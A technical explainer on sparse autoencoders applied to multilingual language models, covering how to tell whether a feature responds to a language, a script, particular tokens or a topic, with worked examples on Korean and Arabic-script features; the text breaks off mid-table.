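# Language-specific and cross-lingual features in sparse-autoencoder decompositions of multilingual language models

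## What a feature is, and what it could mean for one to belong to a language

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call this set a dictionary and each direction in it a feature. They apply SAEs to language models to find out what a model represents about its text, and they interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, or "fires".

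In multilingual models, some features fire almost only on text in one language, such as Korean or English. Script-specific features fire on one writing system, across the languages that use it. Shared features respond to the same content or grammatical property in several languages. A feature is language-specific if a stated measure finds it active mainly on text in one language, but this definition does not specify the cause. A feature that fires on Korean sentences may be responding to the language, but it may just as well be responding to the alphabet, a handful of word endings or news about Seoul, and a list of Korean sentences is not enough to tell which.

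### From text to vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or, in some scripts, pieces of a single character. The Arabic letter ث takes up two tokens in the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, which it changes layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The residual stream is 512 numbers long in Pythia-70M, one of the small models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

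An autoencoder can decompose either the residual stream, as in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), or the MLP's output, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025). Each feature therefore belongs to one place in one layer of one model. Because attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens, a feature can respond to the sentence so far as well as to the token it fires on.

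Single neurons, the individual numbers inside the MLP, make poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one that responded to a mix of Korean text, academic citations and HTTP requests. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so any more must overlap, and overlapping properties interfere when they occur together. This interference does little harm as long as each property is rare. Languages suit superposition well, as Bricken and colleagues remark of a neuron that responded to several non-English languages, because a passage is seldom in two languages at once. Their directions can therefore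 share neurons without often interfering.

### The autoencoder

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the general form as two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activation vector at one token, with $n$ entries. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ turn it into $M$ numbers, one for each feature, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Call the number for feature $i$ at this stage its pre-activation, $z_i$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these to zero, and what remains is $f_i$, the strength with which feature $i$ is active. The columns of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions $\mathbf{d}_1,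 \dots, \mathbf{d}_M$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, sums the results and adds the bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, which gives the rebuilt vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training pushes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ towards $\mathbf{x}$ while keeping few features active. (Some versions also subtract a bias from $\mathbf{x}$ before encoding it.)

The common variants differ in $\sigma$, that is, in how they decide that a feature is active:

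- **ReLU** keeps every positive pre-activation: $f_i = \max(0, z_i)$. A penalty on the sum of the strengths, added during training, holds the number of active features down.
- **TopK**, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty.
- **JumpReLU** gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta_i$. If $z_i$ exceeds it, $f_i = z_i$; otherwise $f_i = 0$. Training penalises the count of active features.

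A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose $\mathbf{x} = (1.2,\ 1.6)$ and the directions are $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 1)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. If there are no biases and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the pre-activations are the dot products of $\mathbf{x}$ with each direction: 1.2, 1.6 and $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2.0$.

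ReLU keeps all three, and the rebuilt vector is $(2.4,\ 3.2)$, twice the correct length. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the 2.0 and gives $2.0 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.2,\ 1.6)$, which is exact. JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.8 gives the same result. An encoder bias of −1.7 would let ReLU set the strengths of $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ to zero, but it would also cut the strength of $\mathbf{d}_3$ to 0.3 and shrink the result to $(0.18,\ 0.24)$. A trained ReLU autoencoder learns better encoder weights than these, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed JumpReLU's threshold to avoid this same trade-off between false firings and strengths that are too low.

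The same vector has another exact decomposition, $1.2\,\mathbf{d}_1 + 1.6\,\mathbf{d}_2$. Sparse training favours $\mathbf{d}_3$ alone because it uses one direction instead of two. Suppose that $\mathbf{d}_1$ stood for Korean text, $\mathbf{d}_2$ for recipes and $\mathbf{d}_3$ for Korean recipes. The "Korean" feature would then be inactive on a Korean recipe.

"Active" means slightly different things in different sparse-autoencoder variants. The TopK dictionary that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama 3.2 1B keeps only 32 of about 131,000 features per token, so a feature can become inactive because others scored higher on that token, even if its own pre-activation is unchanged. Under JumpReLU, a feature is active whenever its pre-activation exceeds its own threshold, regardless of how other features score.

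### Activation examples and labels

An activation example is a stretch of text on which a feature fires, with the firing tokens marked. To collect examples, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record where each feature fires and how strongly. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), for instance, searched 2 million tokens and kept 15 snippets per feature, each with ten tokens on either side of the firing one. Ten snippets contained the feature's strongest activations, and the other five were sampled with weighting by activation strength.

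Many people see activation examples on Neuronpedia, which its *Introduction* describes as an open-source platform with a public database of features, activations and explanations. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other vectors. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a feature's page shows its top activations, some statistics, and the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The page also has a box where readers can test the feature on their own text, which is the quickest way to try the checks described below.

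Many pages show a label at the top left, a short description usually written by a language model. In Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* method, the labelling model is given the tokens on which the feature activates most strongly, with 24 tokens of text around each one, and is asked for a concise explanation. Low cost is a large part of the appeal. EleutherAI, an AI research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 in calls to Llama 3.1. To score a label, Cunningham and colleagues gave it to a language model, had that model predict the feature's activation on other text, and correlated the predictions with the real values. In one dictionary, the first five labels scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

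A feature's label can leave out much of what the feature does. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labelled one feature "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", but the output tokens it promotes most include "example", "sample" and *örnek*, the Turkish for "example". These tokens show the feature's effect on the output and do not prove that it fires on Turkish text, but a reader who saw only the label would have no reason to check whether it does.

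### Six explanations for a list of Korean examples

If every activation example of a feature is in Korean, the feature could be responding to any of at least six things: the Korean language itself; Hangul, the Korean alphabet; particular tokens that are common in Korean; Korea as a topic; the style or source of the texts; or a concept that happened to appear in Korean. Testing the feature on three new texts can distinguish these explanations, at least partly: one of the example sentences transcribed into Latin letters, a Japanese translation of that sentence, and an English text about Seoul.

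| What the feature tracks | Korean in Latin letters | English text about Seoul | Japanese translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean language | fires | silent | silent |
| Hangul script | silent | silent | silent |
| Particular tokens | silent, unless the tokens survive (digits, punctuation) | silent, unless it shares the tokens | silent, unless it shares the tokens |
| Korea as a topic | fires if the sentence is about Korea | fires | fires if the sentence is about Korea |
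| Style or source | fires if the style survives the change of letters | fires only if the style matches | fires if the translation keeps the style |
| A concept that appeared in Korean | fires | silent, unless the concept comes up | fires |

Script is a serious alternative to language as an explanation for when a feature fires. The best-studied feature in Bricken and colleagues' model fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which are different languages in one script. Korean makes the problem worse because hardly anyone writes another language in Hangul, so the two explanations predict the same thing in ordinary text. The Latin-letter test can separate them: if the feature fires on romanised Korean, script alone cannot be the cause. A failure to fire is weaker evidence, because the model may have been trained on too little romanised Korean to recognise it. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026),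 in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found that native-script and romanised text activate largely separate sets of language-associated features. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) avoids the problem of unfamiliar text by using Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters.

None of the three texts can distinguish a script feature from a feature for particular tokens, because either kind will usually be inactive on all of them. That takes a fourth text, written in Hangul but without the suspect tokens. The token explanation is worth testing because Cunningham and colleagues found features that fire only on apostrophes, only on full stops or only on the token "the". Deng and colleagues found evidence against it for one Korean feature, whose activation on Korean nouns fell when Spanish text came before the noun, even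 though the noun's tokens were the same.

The choice of texts can make a feature for a topic or style look specific to a language. Korean writing presumably mentions Korea more often than other writing does, and if the Korean part of a corpus comes mostly from news sites, a feature for news prose will look specific to Korean. Andrylie and colleagues show two features that their measure assigns to English. One feature's label describes conversational fragments, fillers and hesitations, and the other's describes dates, conjunctions and proper nouns in formal writing. Both may well need English to fire, but neither looks like a plain detector of English. This suggests that the six explanations can combine. For example, a feature may require both Korean and a formal register.

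The concept explanation is the easiest to overlook, because a short list of top examples can be all Korean by accident. If a shared feature for polite requests fires most strongly on Korean ones, the ten strongest examples may all be Korean even though the feature also fires on requests in other languages. The Japanese translation is the best of the three texts for detecting this, because it keeps the content but changes the language, the script and nearly all the tokens. It also keeps the topic, so the sentence should not be about Korea.

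### Specificity and sensitivity

Even the right explanation can hold in one direction and fail in the other. Bricken and colleagues therefore test two claims separately. Specificity means that when the feature fires, the supposed context is usually present. Sensitivity means that when the context is present, the feature usually fires. For a Korean feature:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{Korean} \mid \text{fires}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{Korean})$$

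Suppose a sample of 10,000 tokens contains 200 Korean tokens, and a feature fires on 50 tokens in the sample, 48 of them Korean. The feature's specificity to Korean is 48/50, or 96%, and its sensitivity is 48/200, or 24%.

The terms for these measures can mislead in two ways. First, specificity in medical statistics is the share of negative cases that test negative, which here would be 9,798 of 9,800 non-Korean tokens. Almost any feature that rarely fires scores very high on this measure. Second, some researchers treat the label as the classifier and the feature's firing as the thing to predict. The label "Korean text" then has a recall of 96%, because it covers nearly every firing, and a precision of 24%, because the feature does not fire on most Korean tokens. Gao and colleagues warn of an "illusion" of interpretability that arises this way. In their example, a feature fires at the end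 of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every firing, so it scores high under a method that mostly rewards recall, although the feature does not fire on most uses of the word.

The Arabic-script feature illustrates both numbers. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, an enrichment of more than 600 times. That share rises with activation strength, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. The feature's sensitivity is less consistent. In a random sample of text, it missed five instances of the prefix *al-*, the Arabic "the", and another Arabic-script feature fired at exactly those places.

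Activation examples are evidence only about a feature's specificity. Researchers pick them because the feature fired, so they cannot include a miss. Tian and colleagues measured misses by having a language model write new texts similar to a feature's examples and counting how many activated it. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, 82 of the 1,347 features that scored 0.9 or higher for interpretability fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not seem to be the reason, because human judges called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for genuine ones. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature such as "algebra" fires and the broader "math" feature does not, just as the Korean feature did not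 fire on the recipe.

Specificity depends on which other languages the corpus contains. If the corpus contains only Korean and English, a feature that fires on every language except English would have 100% specificity for Korean. Any score that ranks features by language preference has the same weakness.

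## Choosing the dictionary and the test texts

Before looking at any feature, researchers choose the comparison languages, the autoencoder's training text, the number of features, the layer and the test sentences. The model also comes with its own tokenizer. Each of these factors can make a feature look specific to Korean when it is not, or keep a Korean feature out of the dictionary.

### The autoencoder's training text

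Training lowers the average reconstruction error per token, so it favours directions that reduce the error on many tokens or reduce it by a large amount. If one token in 1,000 is Korean, a direction for Korean in general can help on at most 0.1% of tokens, and a direction for a verb ending that makes up 2% of Korean tokens can help on only 0.002%. A mostly English corpus should therefore yield a few broad Korean features, or one feature for several non-English languages together. A balanced corpus should yield more Korean features, and narrower ones.

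Two large public collections of dictionaries lean towards English. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B on SlimPajama, a public mix of web pages, code, books and papers. The other collection, Gemma Scope, covers Google's Gemma 2 models. He, Shu and colleagues list its training text as proprietary and sampled from the data of the first Gemma models. Google describes that data as primarily English.

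He and colleagues tested reconstruction on 50 million tokens drawn from the same distribution as the training text, so their averages mostly describe English. Anyone looking for Korean features can compute the same quantity, explained variance, on Korean text alone:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert^2}$$

If the Korean figure is far below the English one and no Korean features are found, the dictionary may have missed features that the model has.

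Comparing *Llama Scope* or Gemma Scope with a multilingual dictionary does not isolate the effect of the training text, because the dictionaries differ in much besides language. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using pairs of JumpReLU dictionaries trained with identical settings on the residual streams of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One dictionary in each pair was trained on English Wikipedia, and the other on equal shares of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including Korean. The paper gives the amount of training text as 2.1 billion tokens, but its appendix lists 30,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million. The multilingual dictionary was therefore trained on either about 100 million Korean tokens or about 6 million, a large difference when looking for rare Korean features.

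To measure how distinct the languages are, the researchers took each language's mean activation minus the mean over all the other languages. They then correlated the 21 resulting vectors with one another. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{21}$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, the separability of the languages is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The score $s$ is 0 when all the differences between languages lie along one line, and it cannot exceed 0.95 for 21 languages. Languages can differ sharply and still have a low score. For example, if Tibetan differed sharply from 20 otherwise identical languages, all the differences would lie along one line and $s$ would be 0.

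Languages were less separable in *Llama Scope*'s features than in the raw residual stream at every layer, so its dictionaries lost some of the model's distinctions between languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* attributes this loss to both the English-heavy training text and the autoencoder's design.

The matched pairs give less support to the paper's stronger claim, that rare language-specific features are weak or "collapse entirely" in an English-only dictionary. The paper does not count such features. In its translation tests on Llama, steering with the English-only dictionaries produced the intended language more often than steering with the multilingual ones at most layers, although the multilingual ones usually gave better translations. An English-only dictionary can evidently carry information about other languages, but it is not yet known how many Korean features it has or how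 narrow they are.

### Width, sparsity and the random seed

A wider dictionary often replaces one general feature with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Where a narrow dictionary has one feature for Korean, a wider one might have separate features for Korean news prose, dialogue and recipes. Each would have high specificity to Korean but low sensitivity, because it covers only part of the language. The count of Korean features would triple without any change in the model. Llama Scope dictionaries have about 32,000 or 128,000 features and Gemma Scope dictionaries have from 16,000 to a million, so counts from different dictionaries are not comparable unless the widths match.

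Absorption, in which a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one, is harder to notice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Korean tokens are the formal verb ending 습니다 (*-seumnida*), and the direction of a feature for this ending also includes the Korean component. The general Korean feature may then fire on only the other 900 tokens and miss one of the most recognisable endings in Korean. A reader who finds such a gap should check which other features are active on the missed tokens and whether their directions overlap with the Korean feature's.

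Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, measured absorption in dictionaries for MLP outputs. A higher score means that a simple concept is spread over more features. A Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.087 and a Llama Scope dictionary scored 0.097, while the models' own MLP neurons scored 0.000. These scores show that absorption happens in these dictionaries, but the test used concepts such as "word starting with S", so it did not measure how often absorption affects features for a language.

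A second training run gives a different dictionary even when the text, width and sparsity stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They did this once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions, and counted a feature as recurring if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

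By this standard, 42% of features recurred in a dictionary of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, and 30% in one of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Wider dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. ReLU autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common.

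Features without a counterpart in the other dictionary can still be easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activations well. Its assigned partner had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words, often in non-English text.

Paulo and Belrose did not break their results down by language, but they found that the features that fire least often tend to be the ones without counterparts. Many unmatched features still fire more often than matched ones do. Korean features are rare in a mostly English corpus, so they may well be among the less stable. A claim that a particular feature fires on Korean can still hold, because it concerns a single dictionary, but showing that a model has exactly three Korean features requires at least a second seed. Agreement between Gemma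 Scope dictionaries is weak evidence here because, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose, all of the dictionaries started from the same seed.

### The layer and the place within it

Because the residual stream is a running total, one signal can appear at many layers. Suppose layer 3 writes a signal for Korean into the residual stream and later layers leave it there. Residual-stream dictionaries for layers 4, 10 and 20 may then each have a Korean feature, and adding these up would count one signal three times. An MLP dictionary for layer 20 may have no Korean feature even though the model still represents Korean at that layer, because the MLP doesn't have to write the signal again.

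Dictionaries also reconstruct activations only partially. In the middle layers that Ye and colleagues tested, Gemma Scope's dictionary with 16,000 features explained 70% of the variance in MLP outputs, and *Llama Scope*'s with 32,000 explained 59%. The unexplained variance could include some language information.

An MLP can also be decomposed without an autoencoder, because each neuron already adds its own fixed direction to the output. Ye and colleagues found these directions about as interpretable as autoencoder features on a standard set of benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the usual argument against single neurons. Their result suggests an easy check. If one neuron identifies Korean as well as the best feature does, the autoencoder has added little.

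The best layer to search depends on the model. *Multilingual Steering by Design* found that in Llama 3.1 8B, sharing across languages is strongest in the early and middle layers, and separability rises towards the end. In Gemma 2 9B, separability was already high in early layers, and the balance between sharing and separability shifted more than once across the layers. A search at a single layer can therefore miss most of a model's language-specific features, and it isn't safe to assume that late layers are language-specific in every model.

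### The test texts

A parallel corpus, a set of sentences translated into many languages, is best for comparing a feature's activity on Korean and English because its texts differ in little besides language. The usual choice is FLORES+, the maintained successor to FLORES-200. *Multilingual Steering by Design* used FLORES-200, computing language averages on one part and evaluating on another, which had about 1,000 sentences per language. Splitting the data matters just as much when searching for single features. Among 100,000 features, some will look specific to Korean on 1,000 sentences by chance, and testing them on a second set will reveal which ones.

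Parallel text covers the same topics in every language, so the Korean sentences are no more about Korea than the English ones are. For example, one FLORES sentence describes an entrepreneur's appearance on the American television show *Shark Tank*, and another describes mice that used to be diabetic.

The language versions still differ in origin. The English sentences are original prose from Wikinews, Wikivoyage (a travel guide) and Wikijunior (non-fiction for children), while professional translators produced all the other versions. A feature for the slightly stiff style of translations would therefore fire on every language except English, and a feature for untranslated prose would look specific to English.

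FLORES+ also covers a narrow range of topics and registers. Korean verb endings change with the speaker's relationship to the listener, and news and travel writing contains few of the casual ones, so a feature for casual Korean might never fire on FLORES+. A small sample can also miss rare features. If a feature fires at random on one Korean token in 100,000, there is about a three-in-four chance that it won't fire at all in 1,000 sentences of 30 tokens, which is 30,000 tokens in total.

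Adding other translated datasets gives more text but can introduce differences in genre and language coverage. XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, includes fiction and transcribed telephone calls. PAWS-X, a test of recognising paraphrases, consists of Wikipedia sentences and close variants made by swapping words or rephrasing. Of the two, only PAWS-X includes Korean.

Suppose the English sample has 1,000 sentences each from FLORES+, XNLI and PAWS-X, and the Korean sample has 1,000 each from FLORES+ and PAWS-X. A feature for spoken hesitation that fires on 150 of the XNLI sentences and nothing else is active on 5% of the English sentences and none of the Korean ones. It looks specific to English, even if it would fire just as readily on hesitant Korean speech. Computing the score separately within each dataset, over the languages that dataset covers, avoids this mistake.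 The feature for conversational fillers that Andrylie and colleagues' measure assigned to English needs this check.

### How the tokenizer cuts Hangul

Hangul letters are grouped into syllable blocks: 한 (*han*) consists of ㅎ, ㅏ and ㄴ. The standard text encoding, UTF-8, stores each block as three bytes. A tokenizer may have single tokens for common Korean words and syllables, but it has to spell out the rest in bytes or pieces of several bytes. The word 한국어 ("Korean language") can therefore take anything from one token to nine, which changes the firing rate of any feature that does not fire on every token:

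| How the tokenizer cuts 한국어 | Tokens | Feature that fires once per word | Feature that fires on every token after a word's first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Three syllables | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| Nine bytes | 9 | 11% | 89% |

English words are often single tokens, so a shared feature that fires once per word could fire on nearly 100% of English tokens but 11% of Korean tokens. A measure based on firing rates would classify it as English-specific. A feature that fires on the later pieces of split words would appear Korean-specific, because Korean words are split into more tokens.

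Byte tokens can also produce a feature with perfect specificity and almost no linguistic content. In UTF-8, any character whose first byte is 235 or 236 is a Hangul syllable. If a tokenizer has a token for one of these bytes, a feature that responds only to that token will fire only on Hangul, even though it detects just the first of the character's three bytes.

Counting sentences instead of tokens helps with features that fire once per word or sentence, but it introduces another bias, because a feature has more chances to fire by accident in a sentence with more tokens. A feature that fires by accident on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 22% of 25-token sentences and 45% of 60-token sentences. It is safer to report both the per-token and per-sentence rates, along with the average number of tokens per sentence in each language.

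Comparing two models adds the problem that their tokenizers may split the same Korean sentence differently. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reads the token streams in parallel, extends the shorter stretch until every model's stretch covers the same text, and takes each model's activation at the last token of its stretch. If one model splits 한국어 into 한국 + 어 and another into 한 + 국 + 어, the method compares them after 한국 and again after 어. This makes the two models comparable on Korean text, but it does not make Korean and English comparable within one model.

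### The same analysis on a random model

A Korean feature might reflect something the model learned about Korean, or only that Korean text uses different tokens from English text. One way to tell is to repeat the whole analysis on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*) made this comparison for interpretability scores.

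Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise of matching mean and variance. In another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. They had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation for each of 100 features from each dictionary, then use it to judge whether the feature fires on marked tokens.

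For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores from the trained and randomised versions largely overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, in line with Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random embedding each time it occurred, and scores fell to near chance. This explains much of the overlap. Random layers preserve enough information about token identity for an autoencoder to find features that are easy to describe, as long as the same token always starts from the same vector.

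The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires on one token scores 0 and a feature spread evenly over eight tokens scores 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, which suggests that most of their features respond to one token or a few.

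This is a serious problem for language-specific features, although Heap and colleagues did not test languages. A feature that fires only on the Korean topic particle 는 is perfectly specific to Korean, and a random model could have such a feature. So a list of features that pass a test for Korean means little until researchers run the same test on a random model, with the same texts, tokenizer and dictionary size. If about as many features pass in the random model, the test may be measuring little more than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

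Which weights are random also matters. Trained embeddings may already place Korean tokens near one another, so a model that keeps them could yield a broad Korean feature even if all its layers are random. Comparing the trained model with this partly random model shows what the layers contribute, and a fully random model is needed to show the effect of training as a whole.

Benchmarks on known properties of text support the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict properties such as sentiment from feature activations. Classifiers using *Llama Scope*'s features reached an accuracy of 0.879, but those using the MLP neurons of a randomly initialised Llama still reached 0.837. The corresponding accuracies for Gemma 2 2B were 0.846 and 0.798.

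Heap and colleagues note that autoencoders may still capture more from trained models than from random ones, and that their result concerns average scores. An individual Korean feature can still reflect something the model learned. The evidence for this is stronger if the feature fires on many different Korean tokens and has no match in the random model. It is stronger still if the feature's response to the same token changes with the context, as Deng and colleagues found when they put Spanish text before a Korean noun.

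## Reading activation examples: Korean-text and English-text features

Most people start interpreting a feature from its strongest activation examples, because tools such as Neuronpedia show those first. These examples are usually the easiest to interpret, but they are a small and unusual sample of the texts that activate the feature. In several published cases, the weaker examples suggest a different interpretation.

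### The mixed neuron and the Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a one-layer model that fires on Korean text, academic citations, English dialogue and HTTP requests. Someone searching that model for a Korean neuron might have picked it. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons of this kind seem to have a single meaning in their strongest examples but respond to a mixture of things at lower activations.

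They therefore split the activation range of each neuron or feature into 11 equal intervals, from zero to its maximum, and drew examples from all of them. One of the researchers scored 412 intervals for interpretability without knowing whether each came from a neuron or a feature. They considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

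For the Arabic-script feature, they could measure specificity on millions of tokens instead of reading examples, because Arabic script occupies known blocks of Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. They estimated for each token $s$ the score

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

which is positive if the token is likelier in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole. This is how they arrived at the feature's specificity of 81%. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with this score, a figure that falls both when the feature fires on other text and when it misses Arabic text.

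Some of the misses came from tokenization. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, this feature typically fires only on the second, and a different feature fires on the first. Several features together represent the script, so low sensitivity in one does not mean that the model has failed to recognise Arabic script.

The Arabic-script feature also had a close counterpart in a second model trained from a different random seed, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. No single neuron closely matched the feature. When the researchers searched the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly, they found Arabic script in only one example across all the neurons.

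A score based on characters can give good evidence for a script feature, but it cannot show whether the feature treats Arabic differently from Farsi. Researchers could easily build the same kind of score for Hangul, but not for English, which shares its letters with French, Turkish and many other languages.

### Two Korean features and King Sejong

In Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues classify a feature as Korean if it fires often on Korean text and much less often on any of 14 other languages. They describe two of these, feature 67845 in layer 12 and feature 125019 in layer 10, as dedicated to Korean history and culture. Their examples are about King Sejong, during whose reign scholars invented Hangul.

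The strongest examples of feature 67845 fit that description. The top tenth of its activation range contains one text, an Italian sentence about Sejong as the fourth king of the Joseon dynasty. The next tenth contains seven texts, one each in Korean, Italian, French, Japanese, Spanish, English and Thai, all about Sejong or his alphabet.

All eight are versions of two neighbouring sentences from the parallel corpus FLORES+. The test texts include each sentence in 15 languages, so these two could supply up to 30 of the 40 top examples from which a language model wrote the feature's label. A parallel corpus can therefore make one topic look like a pattern that recurs across independent texts. Counting each group of translations as one example avoids this.

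The weaker examples look quite different. The feature fires in 994 Korean sentences from PAWS-X and 995 from FLORES+, out of about 1,000 in each, and few of these can be about Sejong. Andrylie and colleagues' Korean examples from PAWS-X include the result of a match, the death of an emperor called Muzong and the location of a village in Iran. The firing tokens include the ordinary verb endings 습니다 (*-seumnida*) and 았다 (*-atda*), and the "Han" in the Indian name Hanuvant.

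The feature fires in more than 99% of Korean sentences but on only 13.6% of Korean tokens. The sentence rate adds almost no evidence for a Korean-language feature beyond the token rate, because the test sentences average about 40 tokens. A feature that fired at random on 13.6% of tokens would miss a 40-token sentence with probability $0.864^{40}$, or about 0.3%, which is close to the observed miss rate.

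Feature 125019's strongest examples differ even more from the rest of its activations. It fires on 27% of Korean tokens and rarely on anything else. The entropy of its firing rates across the 15 languages is 0.155, which implies that Korean accounts for 96% to 98% of their sum. Yet only one of its four strongest examples is in Korean, and that one isn't about Sejong. The others are a Vietnamese sentence about a Korean neighbourhood, an English one about Hangul and a German one about a show on the television channel MBC 2. MBC is also a South Korean broadcaster, which may be why the feature fires on the German sentence.

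The label for feature 125019 mentions proper nouns, numerals and terms related to King Sejong. In one test, the label fit only 2 of 50 texts on which the feature fires, as expected if most of those texts are ordinary Korean sentences.

One interpretation is that both features respond strongly to Korea as a topic, in any language, and weakly to ordinary Korean text. The dictionary's training text may explain why one feature would do both. The listed languages are English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, so the autoencoder had little Korean to learn from, perhaps only stray passages. A direction learned from European texts about Korea might be the closest match when the model processes Korean. A TopK autoencoder keeps up to 32 features at every token, even if none fits well, so such a direction could fire weakly throughout Korean text.

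This explanation is a guess. If it is right, a dictionary trained on plenty of Korean text should have separate features for the topic and the language. The labels "Korean language" and "Korea as a topic" are both partly right for the two existing features, and which one fits better depends on how strong an activation must be to count.

### The tokens that a feature promotes

Activation examples show when a feature fires. To see how a feature affects the model's output, researchers often look at the tokens it makes more likely. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token by multiplying its final activation vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row $\mathbf{u}_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token.

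A feature with direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and strength $f_i$ contributes $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ to the residual stream. If later layers leave that contribution alone, and ignoring a final normalisation step, the logit of token $t$ changes by

$$f_i\,(\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

The strength $f_i$ is the same for every token, so sorting the vocabulary by $\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ gives the list of promoted tokens. This calculation needs only the weights, not text. Andrylie and colleagues also convert the scores to probabilities, which does not change the order.

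Here are six of the features that they class as Korean:

| Layer | Feature | Some of its ten most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|
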